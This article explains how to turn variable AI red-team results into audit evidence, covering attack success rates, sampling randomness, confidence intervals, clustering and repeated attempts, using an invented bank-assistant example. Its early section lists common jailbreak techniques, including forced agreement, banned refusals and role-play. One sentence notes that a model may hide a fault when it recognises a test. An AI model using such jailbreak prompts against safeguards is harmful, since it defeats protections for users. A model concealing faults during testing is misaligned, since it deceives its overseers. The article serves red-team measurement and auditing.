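# Turning variable AI red-team results into audit evidence

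## How a red-team test works and why its result varies

Red teaming means testing an AI system by deliberately trying to make it behave in ways it should not. The name comes from war games in which American "blue teams" played against enemy "red teams". Computer security adopted the name for exercises in which skilled attackers try to break into a network, and AI developers borrowed it from there, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recounted in 2025 after a workshop on AI testing. Companies that build language models run such tests, as do many that put someone else's model into their own products. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the British communications regulator Ofcom, divides the work into four stages: choosing the team and its objectives, writing and sending the attacks, analysing the results, and acting on them.

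Many red-team exercises aim only to find examples of bad behaviour. Others measure the attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials in which the attack succeeds. Developers use the ASR to argue that one system is safer than another or that a safeguard works, and an auditor or regulator may want to rely on it too. But the same attack on the same unchanged system can fail on one trial and succeed on the next.

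### From attack goals to a rate

In an invented example, a bank's website has an assistant that runs on a commercial language model and answers customers' questions about their accounts. The bank's testers draw up 200 attack goals. Each goal is one forbidden result that they try to obtain, whatever the wording, such as the assistant revealing another customer's balance or changing a phone number without checking who is asking. For each goal, the testers write one prompt (the text sent to the assistant) and send it five times, each time in a new conversation, which produces 1,000 responses. A judge marks 30 of them as successes for the attacker, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 3%.

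The prompts rarely ask outright for what the model is supposed to refuse. Ofcom's list of common techniques includes telling the model to open its reply by agreeing, forbidding it to use phrases such as "I can't", and giving it a role to play. One such role, a service representative who wants the customer to leave completely satisfied, suits tests at a bank.

The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether a response counts as a success. A rule can be as crude as a search for certain words. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the judge from the criterion the judge is supposed to apply. In the bank's test, for example, the assistant might give a made-up balance for another customer. The bank's disclosure policy has to settle whether that counts as a success. If nobody has written the answer down, two careful judges can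 read the same 1,000 responses and arrive at different rates. Judges also make mistakes. Ofcom warns that both inexperienced human reviewers and automated classifiers miss or misjudge harmful content. The figure of 30 is therefore the number of responses the judge marked as successes, which may differ from the number that broke the bank's rules.

A trial is the unit that the tester counts. In the bank's test, it is one response. Ofcom similarly describes the ASR as the proportion of prompts that produce the harm. But Chouldechova and colleagues point out that many published rates count goals instead, and that studies differ in how many attempts they allow at each goal. The one-shot rate is the chance that a single attempt at a goal succeeds, while the any-of-k rate is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. The bank's 30 successes could be spread across 30 different goals, or they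 could come from as few as six goals for which all five attempts succeeded. If one success in five attempts is enough to count a goal as met, the same 1,000 responses could give a rate anywhere from 3% to 15%. Readers therefore cannot interpret a reported ASR of 3% unless the report states what counts as a trial.

### Why the same prompt gets different answers

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The model then computes the next set of probabilities from the text including the new token, so one unlikely draw early on can change the rest of the reply.

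Suppose a tester has asked the bank's assistant for a stranger's balance and the reply so far is "I". The model might give "cannot" a 90% probability of being the next word, "can" 8% and "will" 2%. Most replies will go on to refuse. About one in ten will continue with "can" or "will", which makes refusal much less likely, though the model may still refuse a few words later.

The temperature setting controls how random this choice is. The software raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, "cannot" rises from 90% to about 99%. At 2, it drops to 69%, with "can" at 21% and "will" at 10%. At zero, the software takes the most likely word each time, though in practice answers can still vary.

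A higher temperature can make a model easier to attack over repeated attempts without making a single attempt more likely to succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful prompts to two sizes of Llama 2, a model that Meta released in 2023, and collected 49 responses to each prompt under each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with temperature. The chance of success fell for many prompts, but more of them went from practically no chance to a small one, and a small chance matters when an attacker can try 49 times. Llama 2 is an old model, and today's systems may give different figures. The effect of repeated attempts is calculated the same way for any model, so a test report has to give the temperature and the number of attempts together.

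A seed is a number that fixes the sequence of a program's random choices. With the same seed, the same probabilities and the same text so far, the software should draw the same words again. OpenAI offered developers a seed setting in November 2023 and promised "mostly deterministic" outputs if they kept every other setting constant. Microsoft's documentation shows three requests for a story that all use the seed 42. The stories are much more alike than those generated without a seed, but they still differ, and Microsoft warns that determinism is not guaranteed.

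Testers do not have these controls for many current commercial models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature and two related settings, some values of which cause an error. For the earlier Claude Fable 5, AWS's page *Claude Fable 5* states that temperature must be 1.0 or unset. Contributors to the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* found that OpenAI's smaller GPT-5 models accepted only the default temperature of 1. A user in another thread, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, could not find a seed setting in OpenAI's newer interface and noted that the older one marks it as deprecated. Forum posts are weak evidence, but these are consistent with OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*, which warns that the available settings differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models.

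So the bank's testers may be unable to switch the randomness off. This matters less than it seems, because customers use the assistant at the bank's chosen setting, and a test at that setting measures the behaviour they encounter, including its variation. A test at a less random setting would be easier to repeat, but it would measure a version of the assistant that customers don't use.

Random word choice is only one source of variation. The supplier can change the system without changing the model's name, which is why OpenAI's seed feature came with a "system fingerprint", an identifier that changes when the company updates its configuration. Results also depend on the testers. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reports simulations in which automated attackers received differently worded instructions. The wording affected both the attacks and the harms they exposed.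 Almost all of those simulations used fixed seeds and a temperature of zero, so random word choice is unlikely to explain the difference.

### Why one replay is not enough

People who handle ordinary software flaws check a report by trying to reproduce the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that relays flaw reports from finders to software makers, treats this as a central step. According to CERT/CC's *Report Validation*, a report is only an assertion until someone has replicated its main claims. In easy cases, a short description, a screenshot or a few lines of code is enough, and confirmation by the maker or an independent analyst makes the report credible. CERT/CC asks finders for the exact version of the software or model, an account of how they found the flaw, and working code or instructions. Some ordinary flaws are intermittent too, but usually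 the same input to the same version produces the same failure, so one replay is enough to confirm the flaw.

Suppose that one of the bank's prompts extracts a stranger's balance in 3% of replays. (This differs from the 3% ASR of the whole test, which is an average and could include a few prompts that succeed every time.) An analyst who replays the prompt once has a 97% chance of seeing a refusal. If the replays are independent, the chance that all of them are refused is about 74% for ten replays and still about 5% for a hundred. An analyst who saw only refusals and followed the usual practice in software security would close the report as unconfirmed, although the flaw is real.

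Some companies require a reported attack to succeed at a minimum rate. When OpenAI (2026) launched a rewards programme for safety reports, it set a minimum of 50% for attacks in which text planted by an outsider takes over a user's AI agent. A company sorting through many reports needs a cut-off of this kind. The bank's 3% prompt would fall far below 50%, but an attacker who could send it a thousand times would expect about 30 successes.

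### What would make the result audit evidence

If a replay cannot confirm the finding, an auditor has to rely on other evidence. Audit evidence is information an auditor uses to reach a conclusion against stated criteria, though professional standards refine this definition. One criterion might be that the assistant may not disclose one customer's data to another in more than a stated share of attacks. The evidence has to be relevant to the criterion. A test of the bare language model would hardly be relevant if customers always reach the model through the bank's own filters. The evidence also has to be reliable, so the auditor needs grounds to trust the judge and the records, and there has to be enough of it to support the conclusion. Another competent person, given the same file, should be able to reach the same conclusion.

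That last requirement applies to the file, not to the system, which never answers the same way twice. *Hearsay* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can audit the records that AI agents' software writes, makes the same distinction: "Runs are stochastic; the examination is reproducible from the released bundles." *Stochastic* means subject to chance. The bank's assistant will not produce the same 1,000 responses again, but a second judge can reread the ones it did produce. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) takes the same approach to a tool that uses language models to look for hazards in engineered systems. The tool passes the seed and temperature on to the model's supplier. Since the supplier may not return identical text, the tool also logs a hash of every prompt and response, which is a short code computed from the text that changes if the text is altered. By default it keeps only the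 hashes. These would let an auditor check that a response is the original, but the auditor would need the full text to judge the response again.

What the file must contain depends on the claim that the bank wants to make, and a red-team finding can support three quite different ones:

- **A failure can happen.** One genuine example is enough, provided that the record shows what the testers sent, what came back and from which version of the assistant.
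- **The failure happens at no more than a stated rate.** This takes many trials from a defined set of attacks, because a handful of clean responses is also what a system with a modest failure rate would usually produce.
- **A fix has reduced the failure.** This takes two tests that differ only in the fix, because chance, or any other change between them, could lower the count by itself.

The bank's 30 successes readily support the claim that failures can happen. An auditor would only need to check that one response really does disclose a customer's data. Chouldechova and colleagues call this kind of red teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their criticism because it isn't meant to measure anything.

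The claim about a rate is harder to support. An observed 3% is an estimate, and the true rate may be higher, so the bank would have to report a range around it, such as a confidence interval. The estimate also applies only to the kind of attack that the testers tried. CSET says that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does, and that its results describe a system only at one time and under specific conditions. If all 1,000 responses had been refusals, the bank could have claimed a low rate for those 200 goals and those prompts on that version of the assistant, but not that the assistant was safe.

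Suppose the bank adds a filter, reruns the test and counts 12 successful attacks instead of 30. The drop is evidence for the filter only if the goals, prompts, number of attempts, settings and judge all stayed the same. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing results from tests run differently to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one; adding more patients would not fix the problem. CSET suggests that a test of safeguards should always include an unguarded version of the model. For the bank, that would mean sending the same prompts to the assistant with the filter off and with it on during the same week, so that the bank is less likely to mistake an unannounced change by the model's supplier for an effect of the filter.

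## What a count of successful attacks can prove

The bank's testers counted 30 successful attacks in 1,000 responses, a rate of 3%. Suppose the bank wants to claim that the assistant's true rate is below 5%. Another run of the same test might produce 22 successes or 41, so an auditor can't just compare 3% with 5%. The auditor needs a confidence interval, which is a range calculated from the data by a method that would capture the true rate in a stated share of repeated tests, usually 95%.

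### Computing the range

The textbook formula relies on the central limit theorem: averages of many independent trials scatter around the true value in a bell curve, the normal distribution. If a share p̂ of n trials succeeds, the 95% interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

The square root is the standard error, which measures how far the observed rate typically differs from the true one. The bank's standard error is 0.54 percentage points, so its interval runs from 1.9% to 4.1%.

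The formula is unreliable when the success rate is near zero, the result a developer hopes for. If no attack succeeds, p̂ is zero, so the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 0%, whether the testers made three attempts or 1,000. The formula estimates the scatter from the observed rate, so a lucky run with few successes also looks precise. Suppose the assistant's true rate is 0.1% and all 1,000 responses are independent. There is a 37% chance that no attack succeeds, in which case the interval misses the true rate. This "95%" interval would therefore contain the true rate at most 63% of the time.

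Edwin Wilson published a better interval in 1927. His method takes each possible true rate in turn, works out the scatter that this rate would produce, and keeps the rates for which the observed result would not be surprising. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the two ends are

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )

The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, does without the bell curve. If k of n trials succeed, the upper end U is the rate at which k or fewer successes would turn up only 2.5% of the time. The lower end L is the rate at which k or more would turn up only 2.5% of the time:

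Σ (i from 0 to k) C(n, i) Uⁱ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025

Σ (i from k to n) C(n, i) Lⁱ (1 − L)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025

C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i trials out of n, and L is zero when k is zero. The table gives all three intervals for some results the bank might get.

| Result | Normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 1,000 | 1.9% to 4.1% | 2.1% to 4.3% | 2.0% to 4.3% |
| 6 of 200 | 0.6% to 5.4% | 1.4% to 6.4% | 1.1% to 6.4% |
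| 0 of 200 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.9% | 0% to 1.8% |

Researchers disagree about when the normal formula is good enough. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommended it for evaluations of language models. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) replied that many newer tests have only tens or hundreds of questions. They simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known true rates. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did so less often. They accept the formula for tests with thousands of questions but decline to name a cut-off.

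In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) also found faults in some of the alternatives. The bootstrap, which estimates scatter by repeatedly redrawing from the test's results, is often unreliable below 100 items. Bowyer and colleagues' method for comparing two models on the same questions performs worse above about 125 items. Arawjo's software does not compute statistics for fewer than 15 items.

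Most of this dispute concerns accuracy scores, which tend to lie well away from zero. In a red-team test, the number of successes is a better guide to whether the normal formula is reliable than the number of trials, since the formula fails as badly with no successes in 1,000 trials as with none in 20. The Wilson interval takes no extra work, so a tester has little reason to use the normal one. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson to Clopper-Pearson, which they find too wide. An auditor might still choose Clopper-Pearson, because its coverage never falls below the stated 95% and its endpoints in the table differ from Wilson's by at most 0.3 points.

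### How much a repeated attack adds

All these intervals require independent trials, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. The bank sent each prompt five times, and five responses to the same prompt may well resemble each other.

The bank's 30 successes could be spread across the prompts in different ways. If every prompt has the same 3% chance of success, the 1,000 responses are independent and the Wilson interval is 2.1% to 4.3%. But if six prompts always succeed and the other 194 never do, repeating a prompt adds no information, so the data are really 6 successes in 200 and the interval is 1.4% to 6.4%. The observed rate is 3% in both cases, but the bank could claim a rate below 5% only in the first.

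Clustering is the name for this likeness among trials that share a goal or template. Survey statisticians measure its cost with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of trials in each cluster and ρ (rho) is the correlation between trials in the same cluster. If responses to one goal are no more alike than responses to different goals, ρ is 0. If they always agree, ρ is 1. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For the bank, m is 5, so 1,000 responses are worth 1,000 independent ones when ρ is 0 and 200 when ρ is 1.

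Most real results would fall in between. Suppose the 30 successes came from ten goals that each succeeded three times out of five. Then ρ is about 0.48, the design effect is about 2.9, and the 1,000 responses carry about as much information as 340 independent ones. The interval becomes roughly 1.6% to 5.4%, which is again too wide for the bank's claim.

This calculation is a shortcut. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that an effective sample size isn't a real count of trials, and recommends publishing both the exact interval on the raw count and an interval from a model of the clustering. The beta-binomial is one such model. It gives each goal its own success rate and estimates how widely those rates vary. In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, a Bayesian version of this model was the only method whose intervals were right for small, clustered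 tests.

Ignoring clustering can greatly understate the standard error. Miller recalculated the standard errors of Anthropic models' scores on three public tests. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. On another reading test, it was only 10% larger.

Responses to the same harmful prompt may cluster even more. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) sampled each prompt three times per model, which allows a rough check. One model failed in about 31.9% of responses. If those failures had been independent and equally likely for every prompt, about 32% of prompts would have had no failures in three samples. If each prompt had either always failed or never failed, the share would have been 68%. The actual share was roughly two-thirds. The paper counts incoherent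 replies as well as harmful ones as failures, so the figure isn't a pure attack success rate. Still, a tester who counts repeats of a prompt as independent trials should show that they are independent.

Some published results leave out information needed to check them. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts had drawn a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. That count would be closer to what users experience, because they receive individual responses.

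If the aim is to estimate an average rate, more goals are a better purchase than more repeats. With n goals and K responses to each, Miller splits the variance of the estimated rate (the square of its standard error) into two parts:

( variance between goals + average variance within a goal / K ) / n

Repeated attempts reduce only the variance within goals. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, a second response to each question cuts the total variance by a third, and no number of responses can cut it by more than two-thirds. If attacks on six of the bank's goals always succeed and attacks on the rest always fail, repeats don't reduce the variance at all. The bank could have got an estimate at least as precise by writing 1,000 goals and trying each one once, but it would not have learned how often a given attack works over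 repeated attempts.

### The goals in the test and the goals they stand for

The bank's interval also depends on which rate the bank wants to know. In February 2026, the American standards agency NIST published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026). The paper separates *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on all the questions the test is sampled from.

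The bank can estimate a success rate for the 200 goals that the testers wrote or for all goals of that kind. In the case where attacks succeeded in all 30 tries on six goals and in none of the 970 tries on the other 194, the results put the rate for those 200 goals within a few tenths of a point of 3%. The interval for all goals of that kind is 1.4% to 6.4%, because another 200 might have included three easy ones or eleven. The bank can use the narrow range to show how its assistant handles a fixed list of known attacks, but it needs at least the wide one to support a claim about the attacks that customers will face.

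Keller and colleagues propose estimating the broader rate with a mixed model. In its simplest form, each goal i has its own chance of success pᵢ, and

log( pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ) ) = μ + uᵢ

Here μ is the system's general vulnerability and uᵢ is how much easier or harder goal i is than average. The uᵢ follow a bell curve, and the software estimates its width from the data. The analyst can add terms, such as one for whether a filter was on.

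Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 language models and three public tests. The mixed model gave about the same accuracies as simple averages, with narrower intervals. It can also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on a single question. *New Report*, NIST's summary, describes two sets of questions on which the models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than others. On logic problems, they were less consistent on each question, but their average scores varied less from one question to another. In red-team results, the first pattern would mean that a few attacks work reliably, and the second that many attacks work unreliably.

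The UK AI Security Institute has developed *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues), a Bayesian relative of this method designed for the nested structure of AI tests. A later study that uses the HiBayES software, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, found that ignoring this structure can make models appear to differ when they don't, and that methods like HiBayES remain rare in AI evaluation.

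Effect sizes from a mixed model can be unstable when a condition produces an outcome 0% or 100% of the time. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), a medical study that used a mixed model to handle 20 repeated runs of each patient case, warned of this problem in its own results. The problem matters for red teaming because a safe system produces many zeros. A bell curve of difficulty also cannot fit six goals that always succeed and 194 that never do. A beta-binomial model can represent that pattern, and so can the cruder method of counting each goal once.

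The same reasoning applies to the bank's claim that a filter cut the successes from 30 to 12. If all the responses were independent, the drop of 1.8 percentage points would have an interval of about 0.5 to 3.1. With a design effect of 2.9, the interval would include zero, so the filter might have done nothing. The bank can recover some precision by comparing the two versions goal by goal, as Miller advises, because goals that are hard with or without the filter then cancel out. But small improvements to a low rate take many prompts to detect. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,679 prompts per version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%.

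### What a clean result is worth

Now suppose that none of the 1,000 attacks had succeeded. CSET warns that red teaming cannot rule out a weakness, and says that the method as now practised cannot provide "any quantifiable results about risks or dangers". Kaur disagrees, and argues that a clean result is evidence as long as the failure isn't too rare. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a company that sells security testing, and so has an interest in tests being useful, but the calculations are short enough for anyone to check.

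They start with the *rule of three*, which two medical statisticians popularised in 1983. If the true rate is p, the chance of no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound, the highest true rate still compatible with the data at 95% confidence, of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a clean run gives an upper bound of 0.57%. (This is a one-sided bound. The Clopper-Pearson interval in the table above allows for error in both directions, so its upper end is a little higher.)

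The bank's clean run would give a bound of 0.3% if the testers counted 1,000 responses and 1.5% if they counted 200 goals. With no successes, they can't see whether successes come in clusters, so they can't use the run to choose between the two bounds. Without other evidence, a careful auditor would use 1.5%.

The same equation gives the number of trials needed to rule out a given failure rate. A system that fails 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 independent trials without a failure. Ruling out a 0.1% rate by the same standard takes 2,995 trials. A system with that rate has a 59% chance of getting through a 520-prompt test without a failure.

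Kaur then asks how far a clean result should shift someone's opinion. Take two hypotheses, that the true rate is p or that it is half of p. The likelihood ratio for zero failures is the chance of a clean result under the higher rate divided by its chance under the lower one:

[ (1 − p) / (1 − p/2) ]ⁿ

The new odds on the higher rate are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. For 520 trials and rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.073, so someone who first thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of about 7%. A clean result from the same number of trials is weaker evidence when failures are rarer. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the probability falls only from 50% to 44%.

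The highest acceptable ratio depends on how bad each kind of error would be. In Kaur's example, a regulator starts from even odds and considers wrongly releasing an unsafe system 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, so it should require a ratio of 0.01 or less. The table gives the number of clean, independent trials that Kaur calculates for this standard and for weaker ones.

| Standard | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% |
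|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds on the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Less than 5% chance that a system with this rate passes | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Kaur's two theorems restate this arithmetic for a tester with a fixed budget. The budget allows enough clean trials to meet the chosen standard for failure rates above a certain threshold, but not for rates below it. If the tester can run 100,000 trials and wants only to halve the odds, the threshold is about 1.4 failures in 100,000.

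Kaur also compares a clean run with a run that contains a single failure. For 520 trials, the single failure is stronger evidence when the higher rate is below about 0.13%, and the clean run is stronger above that. As Kaur acknowledges, once the higher rate exceeds about 0.27%, a single failure in 520 trials is evidence for the *lower* rate, because the higher one would probably have produced more failures. A clean run therefore outweighs a failure that favors the higher rate only when the higher rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%. The 0.13% threshold is inversely proportional to the number of trials, so for 1,000 independent responses it is about 0.07%.

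Kaur and CSET disagree less than it seems. Kaur agrees that one confirmed case proves the assistant can reveal a stranger's balance, and that a clean run of any feasible size is almost no evidence that it can't. But 299 independent refusals are good evidence that it does so in no more than 1% of attacks of a defined kind. CSET is describing exercises in which people probe a system however they like. The trials in such an exercise aren't a sample from a defined set of attacks, so there is no n to put into Kaur's formula.

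### Why an adaptive campaign is one trial

If a human expert spends a day sending the bank's assistant 100 messages, adjusting each one based on the last reply, and never succeeds, Kaur counts the campaign as one trial because the messages depend on each other. A second trial would have to start from scratch, with a different tester or a different seed and no shared notes. Counting the messages as 100 separate trials would give an upper bound of about 3% on the success rate, whereas zero successes in one trial gives an upper bound of 95%.

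That 95% applies to the share of campaigns that would succeed. A single failed campaign can still be informative if campaigns like it nearly always succeed against a faulty system and succeed much less often against an acceptable one. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign succeeds when the system has the fault and q₀ the chance when the system is acceptable. The likelihood ratio for one failed campaign is (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, the ratio is 1/9. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 trials without a successful attack to match that ratio when distinguishing a 0.1% success rate from a 0.05% one. If q₁ stays at 90% but q₀ is 85%, the ratio is 2/3, which is much weaker evidence, because the campaign succeeds against almost any system and a failure is probably due to chance. These rates are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements.

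To find q₁, testers need a positive control, a model known to have the fault. The bank could make a copy of its assistant, remove the identity check, and give it to testers who don't know which version they have. If all their campaigns against this copy fail, their failure against the real assistant is no evidence that it is safe. If nine out of ten succeed, q₁ is probably high, but the Wilson interval is 60% to 98%. If q₁ were 60% and q₀ still 10%, the ratio for a failed campaign would be 0.44 instead of 0.11.

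A planted fault may also be easier to find than a natural one, and a model that recognises a test may hide the fault. Either problem makes the testers look more capable in the positive control than they are. Estimating q₀ is even harder because it requires a system already known to be acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper limit for q₀, which is cautious because it understates the evidence.

According to Kaur, an adaptive method that finds rare failures in far fewer trials than sampling would change which tests are feasible. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes work in this direction. Its method searches the tree of possible replies to one prompt, steers the search towards harmful ones, and adds up the probabilities that the unmodified model assigns to them. The total is a lower bound on the true rate of harmful replies.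 In one of the paper's examples, ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.7 had found no harmful replies, so the lower bound from sampling was zero.

The method gives a lower bound on a rate, but a bank that wants to claim safety needs an upper bound. It also requires access to the model's internals, which a customer of a commercial model doesn't have. Nazeri and colleagues mention other researchers who estimate rare rates from fewer samples using deliberately unsafe models, though without guarantees of accuracy. Kaur's boundary therefore seems to hold for the bank, but less firmly for the company that built the model.

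### Stopping early and testing many categories

The calculations so far apply only if the testers fixed the number of trials in advance. Suppose the bank wants 299 clean trials and starts again each time an attack succeeds, without changing the assistant. If the true rate is 1%, each run has a 5% chance of being clean, and the chance of at least one clean run in ten is about 40%. A report that includes only the last run would look like solid evidence for a rate below 1%. Testers who watch the running total and stop when it looks good create the same problem, but it is harder to notice.

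The simplest remedy is to set the number of trials beforehand and report every run. If the bank wants to check its results along the way, it can plan five checks and use a 99% interval at each, which keeps the total risk of error within 5%.

Statisticians have also developed *confidence sequences*, ranges meant to hold at every sample size at once, so that testers can stop whenever they like. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one in which the margin on either side of the observed rate, after n responses, is

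√( ln( 2 log₂(2n) / δ ) / 2n )

where δ is the accepted risk of error. With δ at 5%, the bank's margin after 1,000 responses would be 5.5 percentage points, about five times the margin of its Wilson interval. Much of that width comes from a formula that allows for the scatter of a rate near 50%. Sequences that adapt to the observed scatter can be tighter when the rate is low, and *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is one of several recent attempts to make them practical for testing language models.

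Dividing a test into categories causes a similar problem. Suppose the bank's 200 goals fall into ten categories of 20, and the true success rate is 5% in every one. If the trials are independent and the bank tries each goal once, each category has a 36% chance of being clean, meaning it has no successful attacks. The bank can therefore expect three or four clean categories by luck, and it should not advertise them as strengths. Even an honest report on one clean category is weak evidence, since zero successes in 20 trials gives an upper bound of 14%. For all ten bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each needs a higher confidence level, which raises the bound for a clean category to 23%.

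Correcting for multiple comparisons can remove an apparent finding. In *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how language models adapt to a user's state, one set-up produced 6 safety failures in 72 cases and another produced 1 in 72. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time if the set-ups were equally safe. After correction for the study's other safety comparisons, the figure rose to 58%. *PresenceBench* therefore treats the gap as a hypothesis to test further.

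Guaranteeing a result for every category takes more trials than guaranteeing one overall result. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) compares two ways of estimating an overall result with ranges that allow testing to stop early. One pools all the trials. The other keeps a separate guaranteed range for each category and then combines them. With ten equal categories, the combined range is at least √10 (about 3.2) times as wide as the pooled one. The bank should decide before the test whether it needs ten claims or one, because ten claims, each as precise as the single claim, would take at least ten times as many trials.

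### Whether the tested attacks resemble real ones

The overall rate also depends on how many goals of each kind the testers include. Imagine that attempts to change a phone number succeed 12% of the time and all others succeed 2% of the time. If a tenth of the bank's goals involve phone numbers, the test's overall success rate is 3%. If real attackers choose phone numbers 60% of the time, they will succeed in 8% of their attempts. No confidence interval around 3% accounts for this difference. Hait shows how to reweight the results to a different mix, or to sample from the right mix from the start, but both methods require someone to specify that mix.

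Reweighting can't help with attacks that the test leaves out. Kaur gives the extreme case, in which every failure comes from inputs that the test almost never includes and real users send constantly. A test of any size could then find no failures while the system failed nearly all the time in real use. Finding no failures therefore puts no upper limit on the failure rate in real use unless the tester can argue that the tested attacks resemble the real ones.

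Kaur tried to measure how closely test prompts resemble real attacks by comparing the wording of two public sets of harmful prompts with that of 9,089 real requests to chatbots. Prompts within the harmful sets were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real requests. But the real requests were mostly ordinary, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the harmful prompts resemble what attackers send. Measuring that would require a large public collection of real attacks. Kaur knows of none and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing tests.

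## Experiments that repeat the attack

Real attackers may also be more persistent than the bank's testers, who sent each prompt five times. Someone who wants a stranger's balance can open a new conversation after every refusal and try again for as long as the bank allows. Their chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts, called the any-of-k rate, can be far above the 3% that the bank measured for single attempts.

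### From one attempt to many

If one attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The any-of-k rate for that goal is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For a test with n goals, the tester works this out for each goal and takes the average:

(1/n) Σ [ 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ ]

Skipping the averaging and putting the overall 3% straight into the first formula gives the right answer only if every goal is equally hard. Otherwise the answer is too high, because extra attempts add little on goals where attacks succeed easily and nothing on goals where they never succeed. The table shows four patterns that all give the bank a one-shot rate of 3%. In the second, the goals' success rates follow a beta distribution, with a correlation of 0.1 between attempts at the same goal.

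| Pattern across the 200 goals | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal has a 3% rate | 3% | 14% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| Rates vary moderately | 3% | 12% | 50% | 73% |
| Ten goals at 60%, the rest at zero | 3% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Six goals at 100%, the rest at zero | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Five attempts per goal are too few to separate the first two patterns reliably. The bank would expect at least one success on about 28 goals under the first pattern and 24 under the second, a gap that chance could easily produce. After 100 attempts, the two patterns are 45 points apart.

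If a tester has made n attempts at a goal and c of them succeeded, there is an unbiased estimate of the any-of-k rate for any k up to n:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

This is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n include a success. For larger k, a common shortcut is to treat the observed rate c/n as the true rate. A goal with no successes in five attempts then counts as impossible, however many attempts an attacker makes. If every goal had a 3% success rate, the bank's forecast of the any-of-100 rate using this shortcut would be about 14%, when the true figure is 95%.

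### Comparing 392 attempts with one

Published comparisons sometimes mix up the two kinds of rate. Chouldechova and colleagues examined one in which Huang and colleagues reported success rates on Llama 2 13B Chat of 89% for their own attack and 31% for an established one. Huang's attack kept the prompt fixed and varied the settings that control random word choice. It collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per prompt, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. The established attack spent 500 steps refining the wording of a prompt and then collected a single response.

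A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts, so the gap between 89% and 31% can't show which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have tried 392 of the 500 wordings that the established attack produced as it ran.

The experiment sampled Llama 2 at different temperatures to test how much Huang's settings themselves contributed. Most settings barely changed the one-shot rate on the 13B model, but the rate rose noticeably with temperature on the smaller 7B model.

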